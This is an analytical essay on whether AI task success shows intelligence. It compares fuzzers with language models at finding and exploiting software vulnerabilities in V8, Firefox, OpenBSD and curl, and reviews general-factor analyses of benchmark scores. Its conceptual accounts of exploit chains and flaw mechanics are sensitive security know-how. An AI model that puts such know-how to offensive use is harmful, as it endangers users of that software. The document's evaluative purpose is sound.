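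Inferring that a machine is intelligent from its success at a task is an example of what philosophers call inference to the best explanation. The success doesn't prove that the machine is intelligent, even if an intelligent machine would succeed, because something else might explain it. The inference is reasonable if intelligence explains the success better than the alternatives do.

Shieber describes an exchange about this in the 1970s. James Moor had argued that passing the Turing test would be good evidence of thinking. Douglas Stalker replied that a machine's success would be better explained by its following a particular computational procedure. Moor thought his own explanation, that the machine was thinking, was at least as good.

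Intelligence and a computational procedure may both explain the same performance. When someone solves a puzzle, it can be true both that she worked it out and that her nerve cells fired in a certain pattern. The use of a computational procedure counts against intelligence only if we have some independent reason to think the procedure is unintelligent, as we do with Block's lookup table.

In the comments on the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts inference to the best explanation but says it has to use all the available evidence. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but a glance wouldn't be enough if they knew that many people were making convincing fakes. When people talk sensibly, we already know that they have human brains and probably aren't reading the answers off a phone. We don't have that kind of background knowledge about a computer.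 Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved as we did rather than been built by engineers.

Maudlin is right that the same conversation can be stronger evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person, just as a correct multiplication was. But we learn less about how a task was done from knowing that something is a language model than from opening the sealed box and finding a calculator. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says in Johnson's summary that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such systems. This ignorance makes it harder to claim either that the models think or that their methods are known to be unintelligent.

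Maudlin also says that the impossible size of Block's table doesn't matter. He says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That would be a strong reply if everyone agreed that language models were unintelligent, but he and Chen's group disagree about that.

### Remembered answers and new flaws

A language model may well have memorised some of the answers to a test. For example, its training text is likely to include published reports of old software vulnerabilities, often with the corrected code. If researchers test it on one of those programs, it may recall the flaw from a report. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that it could find flaws in unfamiliar software.

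One way to detect recall is to change a familiar task slightly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes several such tests. In one, from a 2024 study, language models did arithmetic in base 9, which has no digit 9. Seven plus two then gives 0 with 1 to carry, so 27 plus 62 makes 100, not 89. Anyone who understands carrying can adjust, if slowly, but the models did far worse than in ordinary arithmetic. In another test, GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was a likely piece of English, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Later models that reason step by step do much better, though they are still affected by how likely the answer is as a piece of text.

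A software flaw that nobody had recorded is a better test, because there is no report of it to recall. Earlier records are still worth looking for, since someone may have described even a zero-day in an old forum post or reported the same mistake in another program that shares the code. If nobody did, the model must have done more than remember the answer.

Fox holds that such finds refute the "glorified autocomplete" view. A genuinely new flaw does refute it if the view is that a model only repeats what it has read. The view is much harder to refute if it means that a model only applies patterns picked up from its training text. A model that has read thousands of programs with a missing length check may spot the same mistake in a program that nobody has examined. Fox acknowledges in a footnote that the finds are consistent with a sense in which language models are just matching patterns,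 though he suspects that most human thinking is also pattern matching in this sense.

A calculator also produces answers that nobody has recorded. If you pick two eight-digit numbers at random, there is a good chance that no one has multiplied them before. So if a machine's answer is new, the machine can't have looked it up, but it may still have used nothing cleverer than a fixed procedure.

How strongly finding a new flaw in code suggests intelligence depends on how much the flaw differs from known ones. It may be a familiar mistake in copied code, the same mistake in code that looks quite different, a combination of features that are harmless separately, or even a kind of mistake that nobody had described. Researchers could also test a model on two programs, one with no length check and one with the check in an unusual place. A model that relies on how code looks will probably flag both,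 while one that follows what the code does should flag only the first.

Some versions of the autocomplete view make a prediction that finding new flaws could refute. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say that the models only recombine patterns from their training text and, in Johnson's summary, must therefore fail on truly new problems. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated a related view with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it has no idea what to say. A model that keeps finding truly new flaws would count against the critics' prediction. They could reply that the flaws weren't truly new, but they would need to define "truly new" before seeing the results.

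Calling a model autocomplete doesn't explain how it predicts the next word. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a small network that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using an internal model of the game to make its predictions.

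Other networks do well without anything so tidy. One trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but did badly when researchers added unusual detours. The street map they reconstructed from its predictions contained many impossible streets. The training data seem to matter a lot. An Othello network trained on random games passed tests of whether its internal model of the game was consistent, while one trained on championship games, which cover far fewer positions, did not.

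### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. The man who copied the grandmasters' moves performed well without being competent at chess. Someone competent can also perform badly. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who understands that other people can have false beliefs but fails a test of this because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A language model may similarly fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the others. Some comparisons also give instructions and practice questions to people but not to the models.

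Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) use the term "anthropocentric bias" for dismissing a machine's ability because it isn't recognisably human, or for holding machines to standards that people don't meet either. A critic may be right that a language model doesn't search code as a human expert does, but Block's Martians wouldn't either. The critic also has to explain why the model's method is more like looking up answers in a table than like an unfamiliar way of thinking.

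It is equally risky to assume that a machine with one ability has the others that usually accompany it in people. People who can explain what an ABAB rhyme scheme is can nearly always recognise one. Van Duijn and colleagues report that some language models define it correctly and then fail to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would. A perfect explanation of buffer overflows is therefore weaker evidence that a model can find them than that a programmer can. The obvious remedy is to give the model some real software and see what it finds.

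## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as a test case

Since April 2026, several companies have used language models to look for vulnerabilities in real software and published the results. How far these results are evidence of intelligence depends on how much of the work a system could do without reasoning. Reasoning here means combining several facts to reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from any one of them. A mechanic might fix a rattle by reasoning, connecting it with the exhaust fitted last week and going straight to a loose bracket, or without reasoning, by swapping parts at random until the rattle stops.

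A fuzzer is like the second mechanic, except that it can try thousands of parts a second.

### How a fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzers try random inputs. Better ones also record which parts of the program each input reaches, known as its coverage. *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing* (Smith, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny program that reads two numbers and crashes only if the first is 42 and the second is 43.

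Suppose each number has about 4.3 billion possible values, as an ordinary computer integer does, and the fuzzer tries a million pairs a second. Blind guessing would take about 585,000 years on average to find the crash. But when the first number is 42, the program goes on to check the second, which runs a line of code that hadn't run before. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects this, keeps the 42, and then varies only the second number. Finding each number takes about 70 minutes on average, so finding the crash takes under two and a half hours.

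The fuzzer needs no information about what either number is for. Natural selection works in much the same way, keeping the variations that get further and discarding the rest.

Fuzzing a browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs in web pages, takes more preparation, because random characters almost never form a valid program. Samuel Groß of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, wrote a fuzzer for these engines called Fuzzilli. It builds programs from small valid steps, such as creating a list or calling a function, then alters them. His colleague Fratric (2021) reports that using coverage to guide changes to programs works better on modern JavaScript engines than generating new programs from a grammar. Fratric's own grammar-based fuzzer still found over 40 vulnerabilities in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari. Much of the cleverness in Fuzzilli therefore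 belongs to Groß, just as the pun in Block's table belonged to Jones.

A fuzzer can run a faulty line many times and still miss the fault. Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *From Coverage to Causes*, point out that coverage-guided fuzzers often ignore inputs that would trigger a vulnerability because those inputs don't reach any new code. This is probably why testing tools missed the flaw in the line of code they had run five million times. According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the flaw is in the video library FFmpeg and appears only when a single frame contains an extremely large number of separate pieces. Decoding a frame with ninety pieces runs the same code as decoding one with nine, so coverage doesn't guide a fuzzer to keep adding more.

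Fuzzers also need a detectable sign that something has gone wrong. Memory corruption is ideal, because a tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program as soon as it touches memory that it shouldn't. But a logic bug, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, doesn't crash the program, and nobody can recognise it without some idea of what the code is supposed to do.

### A near tie in Chrome

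In 2024, Google's language-model system Big Sleep found its first vulnerability in real software, a flaw in the database engine SQLite that fuzzers had missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI* reports that Big Sleep's developers expected fuzzing to remain at least as effective. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Big Sleep with the fuzzer Fuzzilli on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

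Both systems automatically check code that engineers have just added to V8. Fuzzilli runs continuously, while Big Sleep runs once a day with instructions to review the latest changes and write a test program for any flaw it finds. Groß counted their reports from April to September 2026 in three ways.

| Reports | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
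| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes twice in the table. Big Sleep's total includes many configuration mistakes that hardly affect security. The second row includes duplicates, because one flaw can crash V8 in slightly different ways and the reporting software may treat each crash as new. A vulnerability is actionable if it wasn't a duplicate or intended behaviour and engineers wrote at least one fix for it.

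In the bug tracker, the flaws that the two systems reported overlapped by 25%. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate the overlap, presumably because engineers often fix a flaw one system reports before the other can find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was roughly 60%. If these figures are shares of all the distinct flaws, an overlap of 25% would mean that Big Sleep alone found about 29 of the actionable ones, Fuzzilli alone found 21, and both found 16. With an overlap of 60%, Big Sleep alone would have found about 14 and Fuzzilli alone about 6.

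Big Sleep's total is very weak evidence of reasoning, because a program with no understanding of what V8 is for found nearly as many vulnerabilities in the same code over the same six months.

Two very different methods can reach similar totals, so this result doesn't show that Big Sleep works without reasoning. The comparison also favoured Fuzzilli, which Groß built specifically for JavaScript engines, whereas Big Sleep had its first success on a database. Years of fuzzing may have already cleared V8 of the flaws that Fuzzilli finds easily, but this can't have helped Big Sleep much in the comparison, because both systems were checking new code.

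The flaws that only Big Sleep found are better evidence, though Fuzzilli might have found some of them with more time or luck. A stronger test would use flaws that a fuzzer can't detect however long it runs.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic published in December 2026. The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects and gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix. The model had to produce an input that made the fixed and unfixed versions behave differently, so a vague suspicion did not count. It found 11 of the bugs when it reviewed the code as an agent, 8 when it tried to prove informally that the code was correct, and none when it used a fuzzer.

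The researchers then repeated the test and told the model which rule each program was supposed to obey. Code review now found 20 of the 21 bugs, informal proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found one. So the hardest part for the model was working out what the code was meant to do.

Fuzzers are worst at finding logic bugs, so the score of 11 to 0 exaggerates the gap on software flaws in general. The researchers also assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the rule. Since the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, some successes may have been lucky, though the fuzzing result suggests that lucky successes are rare.

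### Mythos Preview's exploits

In Anthropic's April tests, Mythos Preview worked inside a sealed-off computer that held a program and its source code. The researchers essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it could demonstrate a flaw or gave up. To spread the search out, the researchers had the model rank a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then started a separate copy on each file, beginning with the most promising. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and significant.

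Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, ran the model on more than fifty of its code repositories and reported the same cycle. When a test failed, the model read the error, adjusted its guess and tried again. A fuzzer also uses feedback from its attempts, but only about whether an input reached new code.

In the best-known result, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, while the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the researchers started with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each, or 250 in all. An attempt succeeded if the model could use a crash to read a secret and copy it somewhere else. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines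 a web page's code, and several other defences, so these exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's browser.

Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model started from. When the researchers removed those two bugs and ran the test again, the share of attempts that fully succeeded fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, an online transcription of the system card's charts. Most of the other attempts in the second test still gained partial control of the program.

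Producing the 181 exploits was therefore more like doing one long multiplication 181 times than solving 181 different puzzles. The model's choice of bugs is more interesting, because from many different starting points it kept picking the two that were easiest to exploit, as a good human researcher would want to.

Carlini and colleagues themselves call writing exploits a "mostly mechanical process" of combining well-understood techniques. They add that most people who write exploits also reuse known techniques. Mechanical work can still take reasoning, as a crossword does, but if there were few enough combinations, a program could try them all without reasoning.

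A harder test makes that unlikely. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 flaws in V8 that Google has since patched. All the language models could trigger the flaws they were given, but using a flaw to take full control of V8 requires a long series of steps. Mythos Preview took full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, and only one other model succeeded at all, with two.

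Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, has reported more than 20 browser vulnerabilities. He and another expert had discussed a plan of attack and dismissed it as too complex. The model carried out that plan, although nobody had published the technique. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* quotes Lee, who read the model's transcripts, as saying that it works like a "fairly competent" researcher in the field. The flaws were public, so memory may have helped the model with some of them, but not with that plan.

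### Who checks the reports

Carlini and colleagues say that they had not yet seen a false alarm among the FFmpeg flaws. Address Sanitizer checked them, so this record is less impressive than it sounds. Even a very poor guesser would end up with a clean list if a tool threw out every guess that didn't corrupt memory. A Mozilla engineer quoted in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) makes the same point about Firefox. If the tool detects nothing, the system prompts the model to keep working until it does. Mozilla saw fewer than 15 false positives in total.

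People use judgement to rate how serious a flaw is. Professional contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, and were within one level of it in 98%. This is some evidence of judgement, though a flaw's type and location often largely determine its rating.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers a larger sample. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 90.8% were real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, and the reviewed ones may not be typical of the rest.

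### The OpenBSD flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and many firewalls run it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine running it over a network. OpenBSD's developers have since patched the flaw.

When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. In outline, the flaw depends on three facts about the code that handles these reports:

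- The code checks one end of each reported range but forgets to check the other. This is normally harmless.
- One sequence of steps would make the code use a list entry that no longer exists. It looks impossible, because a single number would have to be both below one limit and above another, higher limit.
- The numbers start again from zero after reaching a maximum, like the hours on a clock. The code's way of comparing them works when they are fairly close together, but can give the wrong answer when they are far apart.

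The missing check lets an attacker send a number far outside the expected range. The comparison then gives the wrong result twice, so the computer treats the number as both too low and too high, and the supposedly impossible sequence happens. Any two of these facts would be harmless without the third, so a programmer could read each piece of code carefully and find nothing to worry about.

This is reasoning in the sense defined above, if the model really connected the facts. It may instead have stumbled on the crash and made up the explanation afterwards. Anthropic also chose this example as a showcase, after about a thousand runs on OpenBSD that cost just under $20,000 in total. But a thousand attempts is very few for a blind search. The fuzzer in Smith's example would make that many in a thousandth of a second, and it needed billions to find just two numbers. Each of the model's runs involved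 a lot of computation, but the model used it to read code and test ideas about that code.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes comparable cases. It says that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified, and that elite researchers rely largely on reasoning through the source code to find what fuzzers can't. The count is disputed. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that Mozilla's official advisory has only 41 entries, three of which credit Anthropic's team, and that many of the 271 may therefore be minor.

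The individual flaws are more informative than the total number. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists one that was 15 years old and depended on a combination of unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. Another was in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. Mozilla partly credits its own improved methods for directing the models and filtering their output.

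### Small models and a page of code

AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security system, soon argued that much of this didn't require a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the function containing a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD. He gave it to eight small, cheap models with some added context and asked whether the code had security problems. All eight found the flaw, a missing length check of the kind that causes a buffer overflow.

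Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which decides where to look and checks the results. He acknowledges that his test doesn't show that small models could find the flaw unaided. Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files before it found the same function. Giving a model a single function and asking what is wrong with it does most of the searching for the model and hints that there is a flaw.

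A critic named Chase Brower then gave one of the small models the patched function as a control, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, with three runs per model on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code and in 12 of the 18 on the patched code.

These models are therefore only about one and a half times as likely to flag a function that has the flaw as one that doesn't. If the same rates held in a project with 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, the models would flag all ten along with 6,660 that were fine. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight on Fort's original test.

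OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b got all six runs right. It was also the only one of eight models to explain the OpenBSD flaw in full when Fort supplied the relevant code. Another model described that code as "robust to such scenarios". Explaining the OpenBSD flaw is much stronger evidence of intelligence than spotting the missing length check, which may take no more than recognising a familiar pattern. To explain the OpenBSD flaw, a model has to connect one missing check in the code with the comparison that goes wrong.

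Fort's third test used harmless code that looks dangerous. The program puts a user's text in the middle of a three-item list and deletes the first item. It then puts the second remaining item, a fixed word, into a database command, so the user's text never reaches the command. Many large models, including most of Anthropic's, wrongly reported a vulnerability, apparently because the code resembles a well-known mistake. The smallest of the eight models Fort tested got it right, but it also raised a false alarm every time it saw the patched FreeBSD code. A single correct verdict on a short piece of code is therefore very weak evidence that a model followed what the code does.

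### What happened at curl

Some of the most detailed outside evidence comes from curl, a data transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its developers have tested it heavily for years. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's code, and it reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer and a member of its security team, says the team found one real vulnerability of low severity, three false positives and one that was "just a bug". Epoch AI counts the last one as a fourth false positive. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing.

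He also explained that the result was likely to be modest because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and the easiest bugs were fixed first. Epoch AI thought the result suggested that earlier models had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found.

Later events don't fit that reading very well. In June, curl's developers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release, more than ever before. AISLE (2026), in *AISLE Discovers 6 CVEs in curl*, says that its own system found six of them, and SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* confirms the figures. Plenty of vulnerabilities were therefore still there to find in May. Mythos Preview's result came from one scan, so it doesn't show whether the model could have found more of them with further attempts.

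*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a larger test in November. Anthropic's free scanning service, which may use a different model, sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities. They confirmed five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong.

The reports were right about 41 problems in the code but usually wrong about how much they mattered. That contrasts sharply with the 89% agreement that Anthropic's contractors reported in April. The curl team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which explains part of the difference. But Stenberg also complains that AI models now invent crazy combinations of options that nobody would use. The scanner seems to have been much better at noticing that such a combination misbehaves, which takes careful reading of the code, than at judging whether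 that matters, which requires knowing how people use curl. Stenberg adds that human reporters are also bad at judging what matters.

Some of the scanner's finds were trivial, but a researcher at Anthropic used it to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

Stenberg said in May that he had not seen an AI report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of familiar kinds. This limits the evidence for originality more than the evidence for reasoning, since a doctor can reason well and still diagnose only known diseases. He also says that AI tools detect code that doesn't match its comments or that violates a protocol curl is supposed to follow. A fuzzer that only watches for crashes can't detect either problem.

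### A clear jump and an unclear one

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% interval is wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even the low end is a clear advance.

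No benchmark for finding flaws was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 organisations had reported. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its model, so people were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

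Cloudflare's experience fits this. When it ran other leading models in the same set-up as Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same bugs and described them thoughtfully, but stopped without working out how to combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. Mythos Preview could often combine them.

The December test of logic bugs provides some of the evidence Epoch AI lacked about finding flaws, because every model worked under the same conditions. Without being told the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Newer models remembered some of the older bugs, so the researchers also looked separately at the nine that no model could recall. The models found zero, one and five of those, respectively. Models have therefore improved at finding flaws as well as exploiting them, although Mythos 5.2 is newer than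 Mythos Preview, and nine bugs is a very small sample.

### Repairing what they find

Fixing a vulnerability should be a better test of understanding than exploiting it. An exploit needs only one input that works, and running it shows whether it does. A fix has to block every harmful input without breaking anything else. Even if the original crash no longer happens, the fix may have closed only one of several routes to the same flaw.

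People who have tried AI-written fixes disagree about how good they are. Anthropic says the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting vulnerabilities also made it much better at patching them. Fort reports that GPT-OSS-120b, given the isolated OpenBSD code, proposed essentially the fix the developers adopted. In May, Stenberg found that AI tools could often offer a patch, but it usually wasn't a complete fix. In November, a few of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to analyse the report and write the fix.

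The worst of them came with the one report that was completely wrong. The report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have replaced correct code with code that contained the vulnerability the report described. Following the report's own argument through should have revealed this.

These accounts don't strictly contradict one another. OpenBSD's fix is easy to state once someone has explained the flaw, whereas a fix in curl may depend on conventions elsewhere in the code. Human fixes are often incomplete too. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes fixes, researchers immediately use AI to look for gaps in them. So the repair results are only weak evidence that AI models don't reason. They would be stronger evidence if someone had tested human programmers on the same flaws under the same conditions.

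### Which parts are evidence of reasoning

The parts of the job that attract the most publicity are often the weakest evidence, because they are the easiest to count.

| Part of the work | Could a method without reasoning do it? | Evidence of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Finding many flaws that cause crashes | Yes, a fuzzer does | Very weak |
| Having few false alarms when a tool checks for corrupted memory | Yes, the tool removes them | Very weak |
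| Spotting a familiar mistake in a short piece of code | Probably, by recognising the pattern | Weak |
| Repeating an exploit of the same bug | Yes, once one exists | Weak after the first |
| Telling faulty code from similar code that is safe | Not by surface pattern alone | Fairly good, over many pairs |
| Working out an unstated rule and finding where code breaks it | Fuzzers failed at this | Good |
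| Combining separately harmless facts into a flaw or an exploit | Only with extraordinary luck | Good |

The last two rows are based on far fewer cases than the first two. Mythos 5 found 11 logic bugs without knowing the rules, and Anthropic has described only a few flaws like the one in OpenBSD in enough detail for outsiders to follow the steps. But even a few such cases make luck a poor explanation. Anyone who thinks the model found them without reasoning has to suggest another method, and fuzzing, the obvious candidate, did not find them.

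## Whether skill at one task predicts skill at others in AI systems

Even if Mythos Preview found some of the flaws it found by reasoning, it might reason well about code and badly about everything else. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Several groups of researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models, using benchmarks as the tests.

### Models as test-takers

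A study of this kind starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researchers calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. The correlation between mathematics and history, for example, is positive if models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at history. They then find the weighted average of the benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. The larger its share of the total variance, the more accurately a single number per model can reproduce the table.

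If every pair of K benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, that share is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.71, the first principal component accounts for 77% of the variance in scores. If they don't correlate at all, it still accounts for 20%, because each benchmark contributes a fifth of the variance. A share of 50% is therefore less impressive with five benchmarks than with fifty. Factor analysis excludes the part of each score that is unique to that test, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

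In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Ilić and Gignac cut the list to 591 because many of the models were near-copies of one another. All the correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are well above those usually found in people. On an IQ-style scale, models that scored 130 on one test would average about 122 on another, compared with about 114 for people.

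Part of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can give them hundreds of questions, which makes the scores more reliable. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a good set of human tests. None measured spatial ability, and nine of the 12 used questions from a single collection of exams. Oddly, the weakest correlation, 0.35, was between two short tests of elementary mathematics, while a test of law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with a test of health. The noisier scores from short tests probably explain only some of this pattern.

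Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models learned in training. Achievement alone could produce high scores across many tasks, just as a student who had memorised more textbooks than anyone else in the class would come top in most subjects.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated this analysis with 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the model sees a grid of shapes with one missing and chooses the shape that completes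 the pattern.

With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, the models generally did worse with pictures than with text, while people find the picture version of this test much easier than one made of letters and symbols. So a model's scores on written benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well it reasons from a picture.

Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary and 15 in its description of the analysis. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This drop is surprisingly small, because if coding tests measured only coding, they should correlate far more strongly with each other than with mathematics tests.

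*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests whether language models' scores on some benchmarks predict their scores on others. It uses public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover fewer than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers withheld some of these scores, and their method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. For language models, then, skill at some tasks does predict skill at others, often quite accurately, though it is much less clear why.

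### Newer and bigger models

Differences in release date inflate all of these correlations. A model from 2019 is worse than a model from 2025 at almost everything, so any two benchmarks that include both will tend to rank them in the same order.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on the same five benchmarks. Across those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the score predicted by a straight-line trend in release date, the share fell to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. So models that were unusually good at mathematics for their release date also tended to be unusually good at writing code.

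Krakauer also divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks within each.

| Period | Models with complete data | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the largest component's share rose while every company was building larger versions of much the same model, and fell when companies began to specialise. He may be right, but the first and last rows are very weak evidence. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the third period to remove any real correlation, the largest component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. With only four models, chance produces a figure that high more often. He also says the data can't confirm a second factor in the last period.

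The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, though still by only 15 models. Krakauer attributes it to real differences between models, but the benchmarks could partly explain it. Once all the leading models score above 90% on a test, their ranking depends on a handful of questions and may not match their ranking on any other test. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks had reached this stage.

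Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Size is usually measured by the number of parameters, the values set during training. Across 4,395 models, scores on 19 kinds of puzzle had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

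This is the most serious criticism of the general factor, but it proves less than Kearns claims. An average of 0.48 is about what psychologists find in people, so there is still much that size doesn't explain. Size may also be one cause of a common ability rather than an alternative explanation. Cars with bigger engines, for example, tend to be faster and can pull heavier trailers. Engine size explains the correlation, but a car's speed still helps predict how much it can tow.

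Kearns also reports that one factor accounts for 72% of the variance that the puzzles share, but that two factors of similar importance (41% and 36%) replace it in a statistical model that includes size. That model also rescales the scores to allow for lucky guesses and ceilings. With the rescaling but without size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. So the rescaling seems to have split the factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

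### One ability or many purchases

Even if release dates and size explained none of the correlation, it wouldn't follow that good models share a single ability. A company that spends more on everything could produce a model that is better at many tasks, without skill at one task helping with the others. Similarly, a big supermarket stocks more cheeses and more shampoos than a small one, so the number of cheeses helps predict the number of shampoos, although stocking one does nothing to help with the other.

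AI models' scores on different tasks may rise together because of how companies develop the models. Companies train them on overlapping collections of internet text and compete on many of the same benchmarks. A company that buys better mathematics data will often buy better medical data too, and its model's scores in both subjects will rise even if nothing the model learns from one helps it with the other.

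Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

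In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half of the variance. Models scored high on a second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, if they were good at long computer tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the writer recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world, in which getting better at one task need not bring skill at others.

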